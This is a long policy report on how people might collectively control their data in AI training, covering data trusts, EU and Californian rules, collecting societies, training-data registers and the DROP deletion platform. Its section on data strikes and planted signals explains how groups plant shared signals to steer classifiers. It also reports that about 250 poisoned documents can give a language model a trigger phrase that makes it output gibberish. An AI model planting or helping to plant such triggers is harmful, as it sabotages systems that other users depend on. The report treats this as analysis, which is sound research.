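In an English-law trust, one person, the trustee, holds assets such as a house or an investment and must manage them for other people, the beneficiaries. In 2019 the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed in *Bottom-up data Trusts* that people use trusts for their data rights.

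Ida would first choose among many trusts with different written terms. One might share data readily with medical researchers, another might look for the highest price, and another might refuse nearly everyone. She would then put her GDPR rights into the trust she chose. Her data could stay in her own storage or with the companies that already had it.

The trustees would then exercise all the members' rights together. They could ask a company what data it holds, have the data erased if the company breaks the trust's terms, and move it to a company that respects them. Instead of reading each service's conditions, Ida would name her trust, and the service would deal with the trustees. Their bargaining power would grow with the membership. Delacroix and Lawrence would like computers to answer the trustees' access requests within milliseconds, whereas the GDPR allows a month.

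A trustee owes the beneficiaries undivided loyalty, which is a stricter duty than taking reasonable care not to harm them. Trustees can receive a fee for their work, but they can't profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries. If a beneficiary sued, the trustees would have to prove that they had acted properly, and a court could intervene on the beneficiary's behalf.

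Delacroix and Lawrence reject a rival proposal by the American law professor Jack Balkin to make platforms themselves "information fiduciaries" with limited duties to their users. They argue that a company that has to earn money from people's data for its shareholders cannot also be loyal to those people, and they compare it to a doctor who owns shares in the maker of the drugs she prescribes.

A trust's terms can require trustees to consult members continually, which makes it much like a cooperative. Members can switch to another trust, but deciding which data they can take with them is harder because some data involves other people. A smart speaker, for example, records a whole household. Delacroix and Lawrence would let each trust write its own rules for separating such data. Like a late objection, leaving would not affect a model already trained on posts that the trust had licensed.

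Delacroix and Lawrence also suggest a variant for data that reveals something about other people. Someone could entrust her genome to trustees who also act for her children and other relatives. That would address part of the problem that individual rights miss, but only where the relatives can be identified.

### Handing over a right or hiring an agent

A legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded in 2019 that data cannot be the subject of a trust because it is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights. Trustees commonly hold bank accounts, and a bank account is only a right to receive money from the bank.

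The GDPR is a more serious obstacle. Article 80(1) lets Ida have a non-profit body complain or sue for her, but it doesn't mention access, erasure or portability. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that people cannot currently mandate a third party to exercise those rights for them, and that legislators would have to change this. They think a national law could do so without breaching EU law, because it would not necessarily add to controllers' obligations.

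That reading may be too strict about agents. Under the EDPB's guidelines on access, a person can make a request through a representative, subject to national rules and a check that the representative has authority. An association could therefore probably send a developer an access request in Ida's name. But it would be acting on her instructions, and she could overrule or dismiss it, whereas a trustee holds the right and decides how to use it.

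According to a recital in the EU's 2022 Data Governance Act, GDPR rights are personal and people cannot waive them. This weakens trustees' bargaining position. If a trust promises a developer that, for five years, none of its 10,000 members will object to training, any member can still object the next week, so the developer has less reason to pay for the promise.

Consent is similarly difficult because it has to be specific and informed. If the trustees agreed to uses Ida had never heard of, a regulator might well find her consent invalid. The trustees could negotiate first and then ask her to confirm, so she would at least get one message from an organisation she chose instead of notices from hundreds of strangers.

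### What people have built

Most of the early British pilots had little to do with this proposal. In 2019 the ODI worked with the government on three pilots, covering the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and city data from Greenwich in London, such as parking and energy data. Organisations were to share data with one another, and no members of the public pooled their rights. The ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* acknowledges that people use the same terms for different arrangements.

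Delacroix and Lawrence helped set up the Data Trusts Initiative. Under the definition in its *DTI response to DGA consultation* (2021), individuals must pool their rights and trustees must make the decisions. In 2021 the initiative funded three pilots closer to this model, for residents of the Devon town of Brixham, a study of children born in Scotland, and patients' records at general practices. In about a month that summer, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health records, and the government postponed a plan to collect the records centrally. A trust for patients' records might have offered these people an option between the government's plan and complete refusal. None of the three pilots appears to have grown into a trust that bargains for a large membership.

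Health data cooperatives have gone further, partly because they need less legal support. MIDATA, founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets people store copies of their health data and decide study by study who may use it. Account holders can also join the cooperative and vote on how it is run. Salus Coop in Barcelona follows a similar model. Members of both keep their rights and make their own decisions about their data. Health records are also not on the open web, so researchers have to request access to them.

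The Data Governance Act gave such organisations a legal category, the data intermediation service. It also defines data cooperatives, whose tasks include negotiating terms for their members. An intermediary can charge for connecting people with those who want their data, but it can't sell the data or build products from it. It must run the service through a separate legal entity from its other business, and its prices can't depend on whether a customer buys something else. According to *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules, a provider only has to notify the authority and doesn't need approval first.

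PONT Data&Privacy's *DGA in practice* (2025) counted 24 registered services in the EU in July 2025, nearly two years after the rules began to apply. Eight of them were Dutch. By May 2026 the European Commission listed 33 in eight countries. France had twelve, the Netherlands ten and Germany none.

Many of these services, such as Space Data Marketplace and Real Data 4 Real Estate, are for businesses, but Ida would find a few for individuals. Schluss offers a personal data vault, and Yivi lets people prove a fact about themselves, such as their age, without disclosing more. Both can help her control what she discloses from now on, but neither was set up to negotiate with AI developers over an old forum post.

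### The plan to repeal the Data Governance Act

The Digital Omnibus, which EU governments and Parliament are still negotiating, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move part of it into the Data Act. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, the reasons are that an evaluation found the rules too strict for intermediaries to earn a living and that compulsory registration had burdened a new market.

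Under the draft, registration would become voluntary, and registered services could use an official label and logo. A company could offer other services alongside its intermediary service if it kept them functionally separate, for example in different departments. Micro and small firms would be exempt from this requirement. The largest platforms, which the EU calls gatekeepers, could not combine a registered service with paid extras. National policies on "data altruism" (donating data for the public good) would no longer be compulsory. Governments could fund intermediaries that are legally separate from them.

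A registered service that helps people use their data rights would still have to act in their best interests and explain the intended uses of their data before they consent. This resembles a trustee's duty, but a company could avoid it by not registering. The registration requirements also have no separate category for cooperatives.

Parliament may want more rules on data intermediation. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the lead committees added new ones to their draft. Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI, 2026) wants stronger safeguards on neutrality and on what happens to data afterwards.

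The small number of registrations may be due to strict rules or to low demand for intermediaries whatever the rules, so it does not settle which side is right. Relaxing the rules would help only if they are what has kept firms away.

### Māori speech recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has exercised collective authority over data without any of this legislation. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori phrases aloud so that it could build speech recognition for the language. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku refused when Lionbridge, an American company that supplied data for AI, offered $45 an hour for Māori recordings.

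Te Hiku released its work under the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after a Māori principle of guardianship. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Others need its permission to use them, and the benefits must return to Māori.

A speaker can consent to the use of her own voice, but selling thousands of voices affects everyone who speaks the language, including people who recorded nothing. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, set out four general principles that supplement individual consent with the authority of a people. They are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

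Te Hiku held the recordings, so it could turn Lionbridge down. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the internet. Its technical paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio in the training data, more than four times what Te Hiku's campaign had collected. Members of Te Hiku's team called this a case study in colonisation, but their licence did not cover recordings already online.

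The arrangement also relies on institutions that existed before the data. Te Hiku belongs to a network of tribes that can hold it to account, while Ida's forum has a moderator.

### Licences for songs and books

No songwriter can negotiate with every radio station and café, so songwriters have long joined collecting societies, which license their songs together, collect the fees and share them out. Several of these societies now offer similar licences to AI developers.

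In 2024 GEMA, the German music society, proposed that AI companies pay 30% of their net income for using its repertoire. In September 2025 STIM, which represents about 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers in Sweden, launched what it called the first collective AI licence for music. Its first customer was Songfox, a start-up that lets people make new versions of songs. Licensees pay a share of their revenue and must use software that traces which songs contributed to an output. Merlin, which negotiates for independent record labels, reached agreements with the AI music companies ElevenLabs in August 2025 and Udio in early 2026. Merlin's members can choose whether to take part.

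In April 2025, Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced a licence for AI training on text, meant for authors and publishers too small to make their own deals. The RSL Collective, founded that September with support from companies such as Reddit and Yahoo, wants to do the same for websites.

Copyright owners can negotiate because copying their work without permission may be illegal, and losing an infringement case can cost a developer more than a licence. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this infringed copyright. Publishers and authors had already obtained $1.5 billion from Anthropic over pirated books.

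A fact about Ida also lacks the title, registered owner and payment history that a song has. Copyright protects how somebody expresses a fact, so anyone may repeat in their own words that a sting put her in hospital. If the beekeeping club's newsletter tells the story, a licence would pay the club or the writer, rather than Ida, for information about her.

The payments would also be small. If a developer paid €100 million a year for a corpus of five billion documents and divided it equally, the payment would be two cents per document. Jan de Vries would get 24 cents for the 12 posts he wrote, and other people would get the money for the 48 documents that only mention or show him. A payment for facts about a person would have to go to that person, and the developer often cannot tell who that is.

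A data trust could borrow a feature of the extended collective licences that Nordic countries have long used for copyright works. Under these licences, an agreement with a representative society also covers authors who never joined, unless they opt out. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets other EU countries do this in areas where obtaining individual permission would be too difficult. A developer with such a licence doesn't have to find every author beforehand, though the society still has to find them to pay them.

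### Bargaining over data that is already out

A company will negotiate with a trust only if the trust can give or refuse it something. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore say that a trust must be able to move its members' data to companies it approves of and withdraw the data from others. For scraped data, the law makes both difficult, because the right to portability does not apply and developers can refuse some erasure requests.

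| Data | Can an intermediary withhold it from developers? |
|---|---|
| Health records held only by hospitals and a cooperative | Yes, apart from uses the law allows without consent |
| New recordings held by Te Hiku | Yes |
| Songs already on the web | Not physically, but the owners can sue |
| Future posts on an open forum | Only if the operator blocks crawlers and the crawlers comply |
| Ida's 2017 post in a web archive | No, unless an objection or erasure request succeeds at every developer |

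Even where people still produce the data, somebody else may control it. In 2024 Reddit agreed to license its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year. Reddit had around 73 million daily users, so the deal was worth roughly 82 cents a year per user, and the money went to Reddit. That May, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership with OpenAI, and some users tried to delete or overwrite their answers in protest. The site's terms let it keep whatever users had posted, so it restored the answers, and it suspended some of the accounts.

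A trust could still make individual rights more effective. It could send thousands of members' objections in one standard file, listing their usernames and page addresses, which would spare the developer most of the searching. If enough requests arrived before a training run, filtering the data might cost less than answering each person. But the trust would need a list linking its members' real names to everything they had written under other names. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that trusts might make people easier to trace, and suggest differential privacy as one protection. Differential privacy would protect members when a trust publishes statistics about them, but not when it tells a developer exactly which posts to remove.

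### Data strikes and planted signals

People who can't withdraw their old data can still join a data strike, in which many users stop supplying new data to make a company's models worse. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated such strikes against film recommendation software in *Data Strikes* (2019) and found that they could be effective, depending on how many people join.

Large language models would be harder to harm with a data strike. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to the size of its dataset raised to the power −0.095. On that estimate, removing a tenth of the data would raise the error by about 1%, removing half by 7%, and removing nine-tenths by 24%. A strike would do more to worsen a model's performance on subjects that few people write about, such as a rare disease.

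Groups can also change what they supply. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues study a group that controls a share α of the data on which a company trains a classifier, which is software that sorts items into categories. The group's members all add the same signal to their data and attach the same label to it, hoping that the software will learn to connect the two. Success is the probability that an item with the signal then gets the label the group wants, and it is at least

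1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ − ε/(1 − ε)

Here ξ is the share of other people's data that already contains the signal. Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly that data points to a different label. ε measures how far the software falls short of the best possible classifier.

Suppose a shopping site trains software to sort honey into "craft" and "industrial", using sellers' descriptions and labels. The members of Jan's club agree to add a particular phrase to every description and choose "craft". In the worst case, everyone else who uses the phrase sells industrial honey, so Δ is 1. If the software learns perfectly, ε is 0. The guaranteed success is then as follows.

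| Club's share of the descriptions | Phrase appears in 0.1% of other descriptions | Phrase appears in 10% of other descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | No guarantee |
| 1% | 90.1% | No guarantee |
| 10% | 99.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 90% |

The club needs about one description in a hundred if the phrase is rare, and about half if it is common. These figures are conservative, so the club may do better. Hardt and colleagues tested this on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés, training more than two thousand language models to identify the freelancers' skills. They found that very small groups could have a large effect.

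The formula also explains why groups such as the beekeepers can easily teach software something new about an odd phrase but would find it much harder to undo a connection it has learned from everybody. They would struggle to remove the insurer's link between giving away hives and being allergic to stings, for example, because the ordinary words that reveal it already appear throughout other people's data.

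For language models, the share may matter less than the formula suggests. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much data. A few hundred beekeepers could write that many posts. But attackers could sabotage a model the same way, so developers try to filter out such documents. The effect could also harm other users, and it would not remove Ida's information from the model.

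*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the mathematics to several groups acting at once. In the experiments of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to about 25% when another group was active. In the simulations of *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), when two groups wanted contradictory results, a group with 35% of the combined membership achieved nothing, and one with 65% succeeded almost every time. Groups with the same aim both succeeded, whatever their relative size.

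Organisers also have to get members to do exactly the same thing. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that mistakes, especially in the labels, reduce a group's success, so organising a small group that coordinates well may be a better use of effort than organising a larger one that doesn't. A trust could coordinate its members, but they would have to follow instructions, which most people don't expect when they sign up to protect their privacy.

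### Trustees' interests and members' indifference

Trustees who received a percentage of every licence would have a reason to approve licences. The duty of loyalty rules this out in principle, but if trustees receive a fixed salary and members don't pay it, the trust needs money from a government, a charity or the companies that want the data. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether public money should fund trustees, as it funds many doctors, and whether a regulator should set their training and code of conduct. They also ask who would pay for liability insurance, since a duty of loyalty does little for a member if the trustees lose her data and can't compensate her.

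Members can also disagree. Ida wants developers to leave out her health data, while Jan might be happy to sell his posts about mites. Delacroix and Lawrence would have them join different trusts. This respects both choices, but a developer could then deal with the most permissive trust and learn much the same things about beekeepers. Delacroix and Lawrence would handle some of these conflicts through public rules that bind every trust, such as a requirement to share some kinds of health data. Similar rules could forbid certain uses, but then legislators rather than her trustees would be protecting Ida.

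Delacroix and Lawrence see low enrolment as the most serious problem. They think few people may want to register, and that trusts might strengthen only those who already understand the risks. Large companies could be required to tell people that trusts exist. More radically, governments could place everyone who doesn't choose a trust in a publicly funded default one, remind them often that they can switch, and review whether its terms still suit them. Delacroix and Lawrence compare this with workplace pensions, and warn that such paternalism calls for great caution.

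Britain's experience with pensions partly supports the comparison. Participation among eligible employees rose from 55% in 2012 to 88% in 2021 after the government made enrolment automatic. But employers know who their workers are and deduct the contributions from their pay. If the city of Groningen enrolled Ida in a default trust, the trustees wouldn't know which posts were hers until she told them.

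A default trust could negotiate general conditions, for instance that developers exclude health forums, as a Nordic collecting society negotiates for authors who never joined. Those societies can do this because copyright law generally requires permission for the use. A developer that scrapes on the basis of legitimate interest doesn't need permission, so the trust would have none to withhold unless the law also required its agreement. Neither the Commission's nor the Council's version of the Digital Omnibus contains such a requirement.

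## Public registers of training data and single-request opt-outs

A data trust can help Ida Brandsma only if she joins it, but a public register helps people without requiring them to join anything, because a company or authority files an entry once and anyone can read it. The registers relevant to AI list training data, AI systems in use, companies that hold personal data, or people who have refused to let companies use their data.

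### The EU's summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. According to a recital, the summary is meant to help people, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. Providers must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". On this six-page form, a provider identifies itself and the model, then describes its data by source: public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, data from its own users, and synthetic data generated by other models. It also explains how it dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

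The European Commission's rule requires a provider to name only the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

This rule might help Ida. Most websites are small, and Common Crawl's August 2026 archive holds an average of about 53 pages per host. A beekeeping forum with several thousand threads could easily be in the top tenth, so she might find it on a large developer's list. Someone who described his allergy on a ten-page personal blog would not find his site there. The domains a developer can leave out are mostly small sites like his, where private people write about themselves. A start-up that lists 1,000 domains will probably name newspapers and large platforms and omit the forum too.

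The rule covers only scraping by the provider or on its behalf. A provider that downloads someone else's collection lists it by name as a public dataset.

The Commission's AI Office checks the summaries. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The office does not check the training data work by work, so a provider that omits an awkward source may well escape notice unless somebody complains.

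### What readers could learn from five summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026, seven months before enforcement began. More may have been published since. They found four summaries from smaller providers, and a Microsoft file that resembled the summary form but lacked its title. The AI Act requires providers to publish the summary in the same context as the model, but there is no common place to look, so they searched using search engines and chatbots and checked model pages, legal pages and technical reports.

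Each document could score up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's file for its Phi-4 model got 33% and 25%. In response to the form's question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Its file had no section on data from users.

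The summary for SmolLM3, a small model from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, scored highly for its list of public datasets. Most of these come from Common Crawl, and anyone can download them. Ida could therefore use the summary to find a dataset and, if somebody has indexed it, search it for her e-mail address. She can't trace her post this way for most commercial models.

Even a published summary can omit the data used to train an earlier model. Hugging Face adapted SmolLM3 from an earlier model whose data the summary does not describe. The Polish project SpeakLeash built its Bielik model on one from Mistral, which had published no summary. Ida would learn from Bielik's summary that SpeakLeash used Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, but her post is much more likely to be in the data Mistral used.

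The grades mostly measure how well a provider completed the form. Bria, an image generator, received an A for usefulness (95%) after reporting only licensed data, for which the form requires little detail. A stock photo agency can license a picture of people without their knowledge, and Bria's summary would not help them find it.

### California's summary and the European Board's list

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers developers of generative AI that Californians can use. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), they must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their own websites, addressing twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. Datasets for large language models nearly always do, so Ida can't learn from that disclosure whether they include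 hers. No agency collects the summaries in one place. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement probably depends on the state's attorney general using general consumer law.

The searchable list of scraped pages that the EDPB recommends would tell Ida more.

| | EU summary | California summary | EDPB's suggested list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes it | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Private organisations that scrape personal data for generative AI |
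| Detail on scraped pages | Top 10% of domains, fewer for small firms | Sources or owners, in summary | Domains and page addresses, with dates |
| Compulsory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could Ida find her forum? | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes |
| Could she find her post? | No | No | Yes, if she remembers the address |

Like a searchable corpus, a full list of addresses would help strangers look Ida up. Forum addresses often contain a username or thread title, so the list could reveal that she once offered her hives after a sting. A stranger could also use the address to fetch the deleted page from a web archive. A safer version would let people check one address at a time but not download the whole list.

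### Training data as a trade secret

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under three amendments to the US constitution, which protect free speech, property and due process.

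On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law, AB 2013, while xAI challenges it in court (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The law firm Jones Walker notes in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that the judge did not find the law constitutional, only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply and that it expected a ruling on the appeal by the end of the year.

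xAI has a point about some of what it wants to protect. Developers put a lot of skill into choosing, filtering and mixing data, and a rival with the complete recipe could save itself the work. Apertus and SmolLM3 don't disprove this, because their makers give the models away and have less to lose.

A high-level summary of training data does not explain how to build the model, and many of the sources are only partly secret. A website's operator can see in the server logs when a developer's declared crawler has visited, so millions of operators each know one of the sources. The trade-secret objection is weakest for personal data. CAIDP describes xAI as claiming that personal data it obtained from others is now its own proprietary information. Under the GDPR, trade secrets can limit what a company gives a person who asks for access to their data, but a recital adds that they cannot justify refusing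 all information.

A search that tells Ida whether one address is on the list reveals very little about the developer's mix of training data. A competitor could try to rebuild the list by sending millions of queries, so the developer would have to limit how many each user can make. Regulators could see the complete list in confidence. The AI Act already lets the AI Office request technical documentation that the public never sees.

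Developers may have another reason to prefer secrecy, since a list of sources also tells people whether they have grounds to sue.

### Registers of AI systems in use

The AI Act also creates an EU database of high-risk systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and for pricing life and health insurance. Providers must file their name, the system's purpose, and a short description of the data it uses and how it works. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. The public can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed until December 2027 the duties that the database supports.

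Private companies that only use a high-risk system don't have to register. If Ida's life insurer buys software that guesses which customers have allergies, she could find the software and its maker in the database, but she would have to ask the insurer whether it uses the software. She also couldn't learn from the entry whose data the maker trained the software on.

Some governments publish registers of the systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch national government opened one in 2022. A typical entry describes what a system does and what data it uses, and gives a contact. The contact is useful because a city, unlike a scraper, keeps files on its residents by name. If Ida finds that Groningen uses software to select benefit claims for investigation, she can ask the right office whether the software has assessed her claim.

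Many systems are missing from these registers. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found about 5% of them in the national register. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in early 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records in January 2025. Both registers have grown since. But a missing entry can mean that an authority doesn't use AI or that it hasn't registered its systems, and readers couldn't tell which until the auditors made their own count.

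### One request to every data broker

Data brokers are companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. Under California's Delete Act of 2023, they must register every January, pay a fee and disclose what kinds of data they collect, such as precise locations or reproductive health data. They must also disclose whether they sold data to certain buyers, including developers of generative AI. Anyone can filter CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry* (2026) by type of buyer and download the results.

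California's registry lists more than 500 data brokers, including General Motors and T-Mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). Stanford HAI's policy brief *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 32 that sell data to generative AI developers, and notes that little is known about how the developers use it.

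The brokers fill in the answers themselves, and CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, has seen incorrect entries. It warns in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that it can fine a broker $200 for each day an error stays in the registry, even if the error was unintentional.

The registry tells Californians which companies to write to, and since January 2026 they have been able to reach all of them at once through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) and CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explain the process:

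1. A separate state system confirms that the person lives in California, and DROP stores only the result.
2. The person enters details such as a name, e-mail addresses and phone numbers. They can add the advertising ID of a phone or the identification number of a car.
3. DROP hashes each detail, which means that it turns the detail into a scrambled code. The same input always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a completely different one.
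4. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the codes, put their own records into the same format, hash them and compare.
5. If a code matches one person's record, the broker deletes everything about that person that the law does not exempt. If it matches several people, the broker can keep the data but not sell or share it.
6. The broker repeats this every 45 days and must delete the data again if it collects it again.

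Brokers report one of four results for each request: deleted, exempt, opted out of sale, or not found.

The request takes less than ten minutes. Writing to 660 brokers separately, at ten minutes each, would take 110 hours. The brokers' registration fees pay for the platform, and the law firm WSGR reports that the fee will rise from $6,000 to $9,500 in 2027. At the new rate, 660 brokers would pay about $6.3 million a year in total.

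### How many people use it, and whether brokers comply

DROP had 325,000 users in July 2026 and, according to Smalley (2026) in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, more than 600,000 by 24 November. That is about 1.5% of Californians, after a $7.9 million publicity and outreach contract described in Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. One reason for the low uptake may be that few people know the regulator exists. IAPP's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* reports that only 20% of the consumers the regulator surveyed had heard of it.

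The platform seems to do a lot for people who do sign up. By early October, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. In November the average was more than 200 deletions per user, or over 120 million in total.

These figures come from the brokers, and Tobin (2026) points out in *What the Count Counts* that a broker can truthfully report "deleted" and still hold a lot of data. It may keep exempt data, anything it collected from the person directly, and backup copies that it has not restored. One deletion may also remove a full profile or only a single phone number. Tobin, whose company sells a privacy app, wants the regulator to publish totals for each of the four results and auditors to compare a sample of reported deletions with what brokers still hold.

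There is some reason to suspect that brokers are not complying. The Stanford brief found that most brokers ignored an earlier duty to publish how many requests they receive. Clym, which sells compliance software, reports that only about 30% of brokers were processing requests in the platform's first week of enforcement, but it does not take this as proof that the rest were breaking the law. Brokers have 45 days for each round, so some may have started later. NAI (2026), an advertising trade group, has told the regulator that its members have trouble matching identifiers. This is plausible, since an advertising company may know a phone's ID but not its owner's name.

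Brokers that ignore requests risk fines of $200 per consumer per day, according to JD Supra's *California Privacy in 2026*, so a broker that ignored every request could in theory owe $120 million a day. But violations have to be detected first, and independent audits, required every three years, don't begin until 2028. The audit rules in CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations* (2026) are still in draft. In the meantime, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) explains that journalists are recruiting users to test whether brokers comply.

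DROP does little about AI training. A developer that scrapes the web for its own models is generally not a data broker, because it sells access to a model, not the data. Publicly available information is often exempt, as it is under California's general privacy law, so DROP would probably not cover Ida's forum post even if she lived in California. It would stop brokers from selling her data to AI developers in the future. According to JD Supra, brokers must also pass requests on to partners they have shared data with, but it is doubtful that this covers a developer that bought a copy last year.

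### Opt-out registers for copyright works

Copyright holders have tried something closer to an opt-out from AI training. In 2022 the start-up Spawning launched a website where artists could search LAION-5B for their pictures and ask developers not to train on them. Stability AI agreed to respect the requests for the third version of its image generator, and by March 2023 they covered 80 million images. Nearly all of these requests came through agreements with platforms such as Shutterstock rather than from individual artists.

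In 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU's intellectual property office run a central register of works whose owners refuse AI training. Owners would not have to deal with each developer separately, and developers could not say that they had missed a notice on a website.

Such a register can list either web addresses or works. Listing an address is simple, but copies of the work on other sites stay available for training. Listing a work requires a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the content. Unlike the codes in DROP, this fingerprint should change only slightly when somebody crops a picture or edits a sentence, so that a developer can recognise altered copies.

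Neither type would do enough for Ida, because other people have written about her too.

### Matching people to pages

A single opt-out for personal data would have to look for the person. What it could find depends on what she registers.

| What Ida registers | What a developer could remove | What it would miss or remove by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The address of her post | That page | Misses copies elsewhere |
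| A fingerprint of her post | Most copies | Misses what others wrote about her |
| Her e-mail address | Every document that contains it | Misses documents that don't |
| Her name and town | Documents that mention both | Misses documents without the town, and removes some about namesakes |

The developer would have to compare Ida's e-mail address with the raw pages, because if it first removed e-mail addresses from them, as the EDPB recommends, hers would have nothing to match.

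Search errors matter less for an opt-out than for an access request. The best search for Jan de Vries returned 312 documents, of which 280 were about other people. A developer would have to remove those 280 before sending him a copy of his data, but to keep him out of training it could drop all 312 from its five billion documents with little effect. It could even drop all 40,000 documents that contain his full name, which make up 0.0008% of the corpus.

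If developers filtered out one person's name, others who share it would notice, as they would if a chatbot blocked it. If Europeans signed up at California's rate, the register would contain nearly seven million people and almost every common name. A sensible rule would therefore require either a unique detail, such as an email address, or a combination, such as name and town. Developers could also replace the name with a placeholder and keep the rest of the page.

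The register would also have to stop people from opting out other people's work. A company might, for example, try to have a critic's articles removed. Ida can prove that she controls an e-mail address by clicking on a link, but she would need an identity check to prove that a name is hers. Even then, being named in an article does not give her the right to have it removed.

### Reaching every copy

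California can send requests to every registered broker because the law defines brokers and requires them to register. There is no equivalent list of organisations that train AI. The AI Act requires summaries only from providers of general-purpose models, not from archives, dataset curators or the many firms that fine-tune a model for one task.

Starting with the organisations that distribute the data would probably be easier. A platform that hosts datasets could compare them with the register and remove the matches before each download. Common Crawl can't edit its published files, so users of that archive would have to filter their own copies. The duty to filter would also have to recur, as it does in California, because Ida's post may reappear in the next crawl.

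Apertus's developers plan to publish a file of hashed details from people who have asked for deletion, as a partial remedy for models that already exist. Anyone who runs the model can use the file to filter its answers, and the developers recommend downloading it again every six months. People who have already downloaded the model can use the filter too, but nobody checks whether they install it.

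### Checking that developers comply

To verify compliance, auditors would need the training data itself or records of what the developer removed. Questioning the finished model isn't enough, because a model that doesn't mention Ida may still have been trained on her post.

Companies that rent out mailing lists plant invented names in them to catch customers who use a list without permission, and auditors could use a similar method. An auditor could post messages under invented names, enter those names in the opt-out register, and later look for the messages in developers' datasets. This would expose a developer that ignored the register altogether. It would not measure how often developers fail to match real people's data to the register, because the invented names would be easy to match.

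### Protecting the register

Hashing has the same weakness as a coded list of blocked names, and phone numbers are especially easy to guess. Dutch mobile numbers begin with 06 and have eight more digits, so there are only 100 million possible numbers. A modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so anyone with the hashed list and the hashing method could try every number in less than a second. Names and e-mail addresses take longer to guess.

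In California, hundreds of companies have both the codes and the hashing method. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that each broker must keep every request on a suppression list, including those that match nothing in its records. Brokers need to keep the unmatched requests because they may acquire the person's data later, but this gives a broker that had no record of someone a code for their phone number. The state can forbid brokers to reverse the codes, but hashing does not prevent them from doing so.

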